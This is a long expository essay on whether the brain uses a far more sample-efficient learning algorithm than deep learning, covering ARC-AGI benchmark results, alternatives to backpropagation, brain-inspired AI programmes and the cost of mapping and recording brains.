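In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that test whether a solver can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People average about 64% on its public evaluation puzzles and about 60% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025.

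The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in 2025, seemed to show that copying the brain could make up for a lack of data. It has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, modelled on the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million weights and training on about 1,000 puzzles.

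The foundation that runs the benchmark tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the slow and fast modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points |
| Let the network revise its answer once instead of never | Rises by 13 points |
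| Allow eight rounds of refinement instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the test puzzles' own examples | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Falls to about 4% below the best |

The brain-inspired part therefore contributed very little. Most of the score came from training on the worked examples in the test puzzles, though never on the answers used for scoring. ARC Prize concluded that HRM was in effect storing a small program for each puzzle in its weights. The network receives each grid with a code identifying the puzzle but doesn't see the puzzle's other examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

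The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified HRM to seven million weights and scored higher, with 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2025). It has the same limitation, as *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites an analysis in which TRM's accuracy fell to zero without the identification codes. About ten points of its score came from combining its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. A later version in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reached 50% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

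CompressARC is a purer test of learning from little data. It starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the examples. With 76,000 weights, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about twenty minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070 gaming card. Each puzzle therefore took at most about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a brain at the central estimate performs in 35 seconds. However, the architecture has some helpful assumptions built in, such as that a puzzle's rule usually stays the same when the colours are swapped.

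Small networks have also become much cheaper to train. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes an ordinary small transformer that learned from about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. ARC Prize's test of HRM had cost $148.50, more than 200 times as much. The two runs used different puzzles and hardware, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that better methods can sometimes reduce compute without more data.

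### Learning a new game in fewer moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures sample efficiency more directly by counting the actions a player needs. The player enters an unfamiliar game with no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored below 1%.

Six months later, models had caught up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human figure is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The human figure is harder to beat because it leaves out people who gave up.

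Astra's advantage did not extend to cost. The run cost $17,332, while the human players earned about $13 per game plus a small bonus. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The scores depend heavily on what the surrounding software lets a model remember. Astra scored 98.6% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one move to the next. At the same setting, it scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software, which keeps only the notes a model writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6. The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

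By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude led on the standard software with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

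### Learning within a prompt

Astra could learn new games so quickly because it had already trained on an enormous amount of other material. A large pretrained model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. For example, given three sentences in an invented code with their translations, it may be able to translate a fourth. The examples affect only the temporary calculations that produce the answer, not the model's weights, so the information from them is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it.

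In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) presents a system that learns this way, using an open LLM with no training on the test games. It tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files it can read later. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on a single graphics card.

An LLM therefore has two very different sample efficiencies:

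- after training: the examples it needs for the new task
- from scratch: those examples plus all the data it trained on

A trained model's ability to learn something new should be compared with an adult's, since adults also bring years of earlier learning to a new game. A model's ability to learn from scratch should be compared with a baby's. The best models now match or beat adults on unfamiliar games, but models that learn language from scratch are still far behind children.

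For premise 6, a trained model's sample efficiency often matters more than how efficiently it learned from scratch, because every copy of the model can learn new tasks from a few examples. Inefficient learning from scratch is a bigger problem if a task needs knowledge that the training data lacks, or if the model has to keep learning for years. An ARC game is short enough for a model to keep good notes on it, but an apprentice surgeon needs years of practice. Success at short games is weak evidence that notes could replace such practice.

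### Where the improvements come from

| Task and system | People | Machine | Data for the machine | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k, five copies of BBF | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.85 hours of play per game | 8 times a single copy |
| BLiMP grammar, GPT-BERT | 89% | 86% | 100 million words | Many passes through the text |
| ARC-AGI-1, Vakde's transformer | 64% | 44% | About 1,000 puzzles | 1.5 hours on a gaming card |
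| ARC-AGI-1, CompressARC | 64% | 20% | One puzzle at a time | 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card |
| Actions per ARC-AGI-3 level, GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48% on average | The game itself, after very large-scale training | $17,332 for the test |

Most of the improvements in models trained from scratch come from using more compute on each example. The five copies of BBF and the ensembles of language models work this way. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) also found in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* that more training on each test puzzle raised the scores of TRM and another small model in every setting they tried. These methods are useful when data is scarce, but they don't support premise 6.

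Knowledge that designers build in also helps. Case and Danger's puzzle solver, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network and uses ready-made detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. TRM scored 8%, but it has to learn some of what Case and Danger built into their solver. A model can get far more knowledge from earlier training. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas Faisal reports 35.69% for a network of 76 million weights that started from scratch.

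There is less evidence for new learning rules. Nearly all these systems still adjust their weights by gradient descent, and the part of HRM modeled on the brain added only a few points. Letting a network revise its answers during training helped a lot, and Vakde's result suggests that many small improvements can add up to a large saving. Frieder likewise attributes his scores to many complementary choices rather than any one component.

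The improvements also vary in how well they carry over to other tasks. An Atari program can't play a game it hasn't practised, and HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without further training. The methods for training language models on limited text are more general, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that they improved results by 9% on tests other than text prediction. Learning within a prompt carries over best, since the same model can learn a game, a code or a file format. But so far, only models trained on vastly more text than any child hears can do this so well.

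## If a far better algorithm exists, why has nobody found it?

A learning algorithm that saved compute as well as data would be worth a lot of money. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $175 million. Cutting the compute by a tenth would save $17.5 million on one run, and cutting it a thousandfold would save almost the full $175 million. Thousands of well-paid researchers know this, so why has none of them found the algorithm in premise 3?

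Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano, who expects profitable technologies to improve in many steps because people make each gain as soon as they can. Even well-known leaps may be smaller than they look. In a 2021 discussion of AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had been. As early as 2008, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to arrive as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people improving many technologies over decades.

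The objection is only as strong as the search has been thorough. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a far better algorithm exists. If past research had a 90% chance of missing it, the failure to find it lowers their estimate only slightly:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

If past research had only a 20% chance of missing it, the estimate falls to 17%.

### Inventions that came late

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that sudden and very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they "could have happened". He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

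Nuclear chain reactions are a better comparison than suitcases or baseball bats, which hardly anyone was trying to reinvent. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, but he had no suitable material until chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Four years later, a reactor was running in Chicago. Byrnes grants that physicists could not have built one much earlier because they lacked the physics, and he asks whether AI researchers might also lack some piece of understanding. They might, and that would explain why nobody has found a far better algorithm, but it would not be evidence that someone will find one soon.

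A commenter on the essay drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if a field as old as neuroscience still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, there is little reason to expect it within ten years. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford experiments with as much compute as a human lifetime. The speed of earlier hardware supports this reply. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained the image network that began the deep learning boom on two gaming cards, each capable of about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. One such card would have needed 20,000 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

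### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. When he wrote in 2025, nobody had proved it, despite a $1 million prize and the lasting fame a proof would bring. He argued that a proof need not be extraordinarily intricate, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

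On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This supports Byrnes's main point, because a proof existed and gifted people failed to find it for 167 years. They may even have had the tools they needed. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new branch of mathematics. That surprised experts. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and in October he still thought it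 was beyond current AI.

The proof's length is harder to interpret. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as long as the original. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computers have checked that version too, but that there is not yet a complete account people can read. His own guide is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Alpöge expects the proof to be drastically simplified, but for now it looks more like a long construction than something with a simple core. If the brain's algorithm is like the proof in its present form, lsusr's "handful of scientific papers" will not be enough to describe it.

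To find the proof, Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and pointed Claude to the right version of the full problem. Claude then went well beyond what he had done. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. So people's long failure to solve a problem is a poor guide to how long it will stay unsolved once machines can search too. Byrnes had expected LLMs to help find the next kind of AI only in the way that earlier research tools such as Google did, but in mathematics they have already done much more.

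However, learning algorithms differ from proofs in two ways. First, a good algorithm is easier to overlook. Anyone with a large enough computer can check a proof, and Rubinstein's machines checked the shortened one in about five hours. Testing a learning algorithm at the scale of a human lifetime costs well over a million dollars, and a bad result may mean only that the testers chose the wrong settings. The second difference, which supports Christiano's view, is that an algorithm slightly better than the current one earns money at once, whereas nobody wins a prize for most of a proof.

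### Has deep learning already found it?

Perhaps nobody has found an algorithm radically different from deep learning because the brain doesn't use one. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, takes this view in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023). He argues that the cortex and deep learning both use huge networks with little built-in structure, learn mainly by predicting their inputs, and tend to form similar internal representations. He attributes most of the remaining differences to hardware, though he admits to stating this more strongly than he believes it.

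A brain has to fit inside a skull and learn from one moment at a time, in the order they happen, while a graphics chip can process thousands of shuffled examples together. A brain also keeps the connections it needs and prunes the rest. Engineers use chips that work best on dense blocks of numbers, so they fit dense networks to problems whose real structure is probably sparse. This works but uses more computation. If Millidge is right, the brain does compute more efficiently, but much of that efficiency can't be achieved on the chips in premise 4.

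Some neuroscience suggests the same thing. The University of Oxford describes a model by Kevin Nejad and colleagues in which the layers of the cortex carry out self-supervised learning. This means learning by predicting parts of the input, as LLMs do. The model is still a hypothesis, but it makes predictions that experimenters can test.

Millidge thinks AI researchers can still learn from the brain. In an earlier essay, *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), he estimated that the brain's two main language areas have 400 to 700 billion connections, about as many as the largest language models of the day had weights. Since those models were roughly as good at language as people, give or take a factor of ten, he concluded that brains and machines get similar ability from each connection. But he thought the brain probably learns more from each example, partly because natural selection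 would have strongly favored this, while AI researchers had been short of compute and had little reason to save data. This is a plausible answer to Christiano as far as data goes, because nobody had searched very hard for data-efficient algorithms that the industry didn't yet need.

Another argument for the rival view is that quite different architectures perform similarly. Language models such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba pass a running summary from word to word instead of comparing every word with every other, as transformers do. They perform nearly as well as transformers of the same size. In *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (Burger, Ahmad and Fusi), Nicolò Fusi of Microsoft Research says he believes such designs are good enough to learn from language, and that transformers became dominant largely because they run so efficiently on parallel hardware.

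If all reasonable designs perform about equally well, there may be no much better algorithm to find. But these designs all learn by the same method from the same sort of text, so the method could be what limits them. Architecture also makes some difference. Byrnes points out that in 2020 transformers and an older design, the LSTM, improved with compute along visibly different curves. To find out whether the shared method is the limit, researchers would have to change how networks learn.

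### How backpropagation assigns credit

When a network gives a wrong answer, its trainers need to know which of its weights to change and by how much. This is the credit assignment problem, and backpropagation solves it with the chain rule of calculus. Take a tiny network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

hidden = w₁ × input

output = w₂ × hidden

If the input is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, the output is 1. Suppose the right answer is 2, so that the error (output minus target) is −1. The slope of half the squared error with respect to each weight is:

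- for w₂: error × hidden = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5
- for w₁: error × w₂ × input = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises to 2.05 and w₁ to 0.7, and the output becomes 1.435, which is closer to 2.

Any rival to backpropagation has to compete with a method that uses very little compute. In a network with a trillion weights, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, using about twice the compute needed to run the network once. Measuring those effects by changing one weight at a time would require running the network a trillion times.

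Neurons probably can't carry out backpropagation literally. The slope for w₁ contains w₂, so the change in the first synapse would have to depend on the strength of another synapse further along, and no known mechanism sends that information back. Nerve fibres carry spikes in one direction, so the errors would need separate return connections. The cortex has plenty of feedback connections, but they don't mirror the forward ones, and they change the receiving neurons' ongoing activity. Backpropagation also has to store each unit's activity until the error arrives. For a sequence such as a sentence, it has to work backwards through the whole record, while a brain is already processing the next one.

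### Learning without backpropagation

Researchers have proposed several ways round these problems. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published feedback alignment, in which errors travel back through fixed random connections and the forward weights adjust until that feedback becomes useful. The method works well on handwritten digits but badly on harder tasks. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photograph. Their network got about 93% of images wrong, against 71% for a similar network trained with backpropagation. A year later, another group added a local rule that lets the feedback connections learn to match the forward ones, and came close to backpropagation's accuracy on the same photographs. Being unable to copy weights backwards is therefore probably not a fundamental barrier for the brain.

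Predictive coding departs further from the standard method. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate units hold the error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. During training, the network receives both the input and the right answer, and its activity shifts step by step until the errors are as small as possible. Each connection changes only after that, by an amount that depends on the activity at one end and the remaining error at the other, so a synapse needs only information that is close by.

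In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that this procedure can approximate backpropagation, and in 2020 Millidge and two colleagues extended the result to nearly all standard architectures. The drawback is that settling takes time. A commenter on *predictive coding has been unified with backpropagation* mentions a hundredfold slowdown, which would raise the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run from $1.75 million to $175 million. A brain might avoid this slowdown because all its neurons can settle at the same time, but a chip has to calculate every step.

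Predictive coding networks have also been hard to make deep. Researchers did not reliably train ones with more than a hundred layers until 2025, and they did so on simple image tasks. Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, roughly matched backpropagation on handwritten digits and did somewhat worse on small photographs. No AI company has announced a frontier model trained with any of these learning rules.

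Most of this work can't support premise 3 even when it succeeds. A rule that approximates the slopes that backpropagation computes will at best learn as well as backpropagation, and on ordinary chips it usually takes more compute. Such a rule might explain how brains learn, or suit new hardware, without reducing the compute needed to train a model.

In 2024 Yuhang Song, Millidge, Bogacz and colleagues reported that networks whose activity settles before their weights change can learn better than backpropagation under conditions like an animal's, such as seeing one example at a time or having to learn a new task without losing an old one. Backpropagation adjusts each weight as if the others would stay fixed, so its changes can interfere with one another. Settling first reduces this interference. The networks were small, and AI companies avoid the problem by shuffling their data and training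 on large batches. Still, the result is the right kind of evidence for a better learning rule, and the conditions tested matter for AI that has to keep learning while in use.

### Ideas that became standard

Evolution keeps a change only if it is immediately helpful, or at least harmless. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many parts, each useful by itself. If so, researchers should have found some of those parts already, and they have.

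The artificial neuron came from people trying to explain the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that a neuron works like a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that each neuron seemed to respond most strongly to a particular stimulus, such as a bar at one spot on the retina (*The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, 2020). Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network modeled on this finding in 1980, and Yann LeCun combined a similar design with backpropagation in 1989 to make the modern convolutional network.

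Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' models of how animals learn from rewards. It also helped neuroscientists, who found in the 1990s that dopamine neurons fire much as an existing reinforcement learning algorithm would predict. In 2013, DeepMind taught a network to play Atari games by training it on stored experiences in random order, a method the researchers later compared with replay in the hippocampus.

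These successes weaken the claim that AI researchers have ignored the brain. They also show that a good idea can take decades to catch on. Convolutional networks won the ImageNet competition in 2012, 32 years after Fukushima's design, and backpropagation, which several people had worked out by the 1970s, took about as long to dominate the field. Both lost to other methods until computers and datasets had grown enough, and most experts had stopped expecting much of them. This may be a better precedent for premise 3 than the Riemann hypothesis, because an important part of the brain's algorithm could already be described in an old paper that nobody has tested at scale.

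Byrnes accepts that engineers already use many of the brain's methods, including feedback, learning from rewards and learning by prediction. He thinks the cortex's algorithm is the only useful one they haven't found. Another commenter used the steam engine to explain why copying only part of the brain might give disappointing results. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

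### Programmes that set out to copy the brain

Several organisations have tried to get to AI, or to a working brain simulation, by following biology more closely.

| Programme | Years | Money | Result on a shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | 2013 to 2023 | About €600 million | None; it produced atlases, simulation tools and chips |
| Numenta | Since 2005 | Private, mostly from its founder | Top score on its own test of anomaly detection, by a small margin |
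| Thousand Brains Project | Since 2024 | At least $2.69 million from the Gates Foundation | Learned 77 household objects with little computation |
| Vicarious | 2010 to 2022 | More than $120 million | Matched or beat a deep network at reading text, with 300 times less data |
| Verses | Since 2018 | Tens of millions of dollars | Beat two leading programs on ten simple games it had designed |

The Human Brain Project was the largest such effort, but it was only loosely a search for a learning algorithm. Its leader, Markram, had talked of simulating a human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project produced detailed brain maps and shared software, but no simulation of a whole human brain. It is good evidence that money and detail alone don't produce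 an understanding of the brain's algorithm, but it never tested a brain-like learning algorithm against a mainstream one.

Numenta has tried more directly to work out the principles of the cortex and apply them to AI, which is why Jeff Hawkins, who had made his money from the Palm handheld computer, founded it. Subutai Ahmad, its chief technology officer, tells Burger and colleagues that no one at Numenta expected the work to take this long. Numenta's Thousand Brains theory starts, like Byrnes's argument, from Mountcastle's claim that the cortex repeats one circuit. Ahmad says there are about 100,000 of these circuits, called cortical columns. In the theory, each column builds its own complete model of the things it senses, and the columns vote on what is there.

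For years, Numenta's main product was software that learned patterns in a stream of measurements and flagged unusual events. On a benchmark the company published in 2015, the software scored about 70 out of 100, and an outside programmer's much simpler method later scored almost the same. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has since built an open-source system that learns an object's shape by moving a sensor over it. It can learn new objects from very little experience without forgetting old ones. But its designers built in the assumption that the world consists of rigid objects in three-dimensional space, so a comparison with a general-purpose transformer is biased in its favor.

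Vicarious produced the best result of the group. In 2017 its researchers, led by Numenta's co-founder Dileep George, published a vision model based on the feedback connections of the visual cortex. It solved two-thirds of the distorted-text puzzles that websites then used to keep out bots. On a standard test of reading text in photographs, it slightly outperformed a leading deep network with about a three-hundredth of the training images. But training images of text were easy to produce, so needing fewer of them had little commercial value, and nobody extended the method to language or general reasoning. Vicarious moved into robotics, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million, less than its investors had put in.

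Verses bases its work on active inference, a theory developed by its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory says that a brain acts and learns so as to make its experience less surprising. The company's AXIOM system (2025) represents a game as a set of moving objects and updates its model of the game after each frame without gradient descent. With 10,000 moves per game, it learned faster than DreamerV3 and BBF, two of the programs tested on Atari 100k. The games suited AXIOM because they had plain backgrounds and clearly separate objects. A win on the standard Atari set would be much stronger evidence.

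Newer efforts have had mixed results. Graz University of Technology and partners including Italy's National Research Council have built a planning model from three ideas about the hippocampus. *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* (Liu, 2026) reports that the model forms a map of how situations relate, spontaneously generates possible futures and breaks plans into reusable parts. The team tested it on finding a route in two dimensions, locating itself in an abstract space, and assembling and taking apart block structures. It can cope with changed conditions without retraining. The researchers present it as an option for robots with limited power and don't mean it to replace LLMs, so it is weak evidence about how to train a general intelligence. Sapient's HRM has brain-inspired fast and slow modules, but most of its score came from other sources. Flapping Airplanes has $180 million, far more than any of the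 earlier start-ups had at the beginning, but the funding is too recent to have produced a conclusive result.

### Too little compute, or a bad approach?

Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has tested a brain-like algorithm at the scale of a brain. At Cotra's 2019 price of $10 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, Vicarious's entire $120 million would have bought twelve lifetimes of compute. Today, the Gates Foundation's grant to the Thousand Brains Project would buy about one and a half lifetimes, and Flapping Airplanes could afford about a hundred.

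The list of programmes also over-represents failures, because when an idea from neuroscience works, other researchers adopt it and people stop thinking of it as brain-inspired. Convolutional networks, for example, would look like a major success for the brain-inspired approach if a single company had owned them.

Money doesn't fully explain why nobody has found a better algorithm, though. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and set out to learn from the brain. Since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the company has had neuroscientists, strong engineers and enormous amounts of compute. It used what it could from neuroscience, and its best systems still learn by backpropagation.

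Small brains are a further problem for the excuse. According to Millidge, a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person. If its brain compute is smaller in proportion, it performs 10¹² FLOP/s, and a mouse grows up in about two months:

10¹² FLOP/s × 5 × 10⁶ s = 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An RTX 4090 could do that in about seventeen hours, and a gaming card from 2012 could have done it in five weeks. Memory would be a tighter constraint than processing power, and somebody would have to supply a realistic body and surroundings. But for more than a decade, a modest laboratory has had enough processing power to train a mouse-like AI if it had known how, and nobody has done it.

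Lack of compute is an especially weak explanation for why nobody has found the kind of algorithm Byrnes proposes. He thinks training an AGI would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which costs around $35,000 at current rental prices. If he is right, almost any university department could afford the decisive experiment and lacks only the idea. The failures so far are therefore stronger evidence against an algorithm that needs as little compute as his than against one that needs a full lifetime of compute, or several, before its advantage appears.

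## Could mapping and recording brains reveal the learning algorithm?

Numenta and Vicarious had to start from theories of the cortex, partly because nobody had a detailed wiring diagram to check those theories against. Neuroscientists can now make such diagrams, called connectomes, for small brains and for small pieces of large ones. They can also record thousands of neurons at once and watch single synapses change while an animal learns. Researchers might be able to use one of these methods to find the brain's learning algorithm if it is too hard to guess.

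### How to make a connectome

Researchers treat a dead animal's brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice in enough detail to show individual synapses. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then proofread the result for places where the software has split one neuron into several or merged several into one.

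Proofreading takes the most labour. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts it at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has many more branches. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons:

70 million neurons × 40 hours = 2.8 billion hours

That is a year's full-time work for 1.4 million people.

The finished map still lacks much of what determines how a brain behaves. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy captures very little about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors its synapses have or where its ion channels are. These details affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. The size of a synapse is only a rough guide to its strength. The map also omits hormones and other signals that spread between cells without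 crossing a synapse.

For premise 3, the worst omission is change over time. A connectome comes from one brain at one moment, so it doesn't show how any connection came about. It is a bit like an imprecise copy of a trained network's weights without the program that trained them, and premise 3 is about the brain's equivalent of that program.

### From the worm to the mouse

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 16 years to map, according to Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. Researchers have since mapped nine more worms completely. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, from a female. In September 2026, a team from Janelia Research Campus, Google and elsewhere added a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the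 largest brain map so far. It contains more than 166,000 neurons (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*) and 125 million connections (Darth Sahara, 2026, *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей*).

In mammals, researchers have mapped only samples of brain tissue. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched short videos, then mapped the cubic millimetre of tissue they had recorded from (Princeton University, 2025).

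| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 | Complete |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | Over 50 million | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,000 | 125 million | Complete |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million | A small fraction of neurons |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | About 150 million | 104 neurons |

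The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample is less than a millionth of a human one. A larval zebrafish may soon be the first vertebrate with both a map and recordings of nearly its whole brain. Schons reports that researchers recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish, imaged its brain afterwards and expected to finish the map in 2026.

### The price of a whole brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. When Schons read those figures, he thought the idea of emulating a brain was absurd. He now believes a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million.

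He gives three reasons. First, Google's AI system PATHFINDER, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, rejects implausible neuron shapes and cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Second, expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer like the one in nappies until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. Third, the non-profit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which fluorescent labels turn into a colour code that lets software match fragments of the same cell. E11 Bio (2024) estimates that imaging expanded tissue costs a tenth as much as electron microscopy.

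Applying those savings to Wellcome's figures gives a rough check:

- proofreading: $7 billion to $21 billion ÷ 80 ≈ $90 million to $260 million
- imaging: $200 million to $300 million ÷ 10 = $20 million to $30 million
- total: about $110 million to $290 million

So $100 million is optimistic but plausible. In the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and later ones tens of millions. For a human brain, he simply multiplies by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first map. Storage would be a problem too. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

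More automation is likely. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions, covering four species, for training AI systems to proofread.

### Recording living brains

Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. To record the most neurons, researchers genetically alter them to glow when active. In mice, this method can record about a million neurons about twenty times a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many cells. Electrodes can detect every spike, but only in up to a few thousand neurons, and inserting them damages tissue.

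Schons uses 200 measurements per neuron per second as the target:

- needed for a mouse: 70 million × 200 = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ measurements a second
- best so far: 1 million × 20 = 2 × 10⁷ measurements a second

The shortfall is a factor of 700 for a mouse and 860,000 for a person. Mapping uses dead tissue, so it can go as slowly as the budget requires, but recording has to capture a living animal's brain activity as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of mammal brains to arrive long before full recordings. They plan to learn how wiring relates to activity in worms, flies and fish, then use that relationship to infer activity from mammals' wiring.

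### Predicting a fly's vision from its wiring

This plan has already worked for part of a fly. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage or how strong a single synapse is. They assumed that all neurons of a type have the same response speed and resting voltage, and that all synapses between the same two types are equally strong. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the map.

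They set those numbers by training the network with gradient descent to detect movement in video clips, using no recordings of real neurons. They trained fifty versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier experiments on flies. Taken together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or darkening. The models also identified the two families of cells known to respond to movement in particular directions.

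Both the real wiring and training on the task were necessary. With the real wiring but random settings, the network predicted preferences for light or dark, but not for direction. Networks with only the average connections between cell types did badly even after training.

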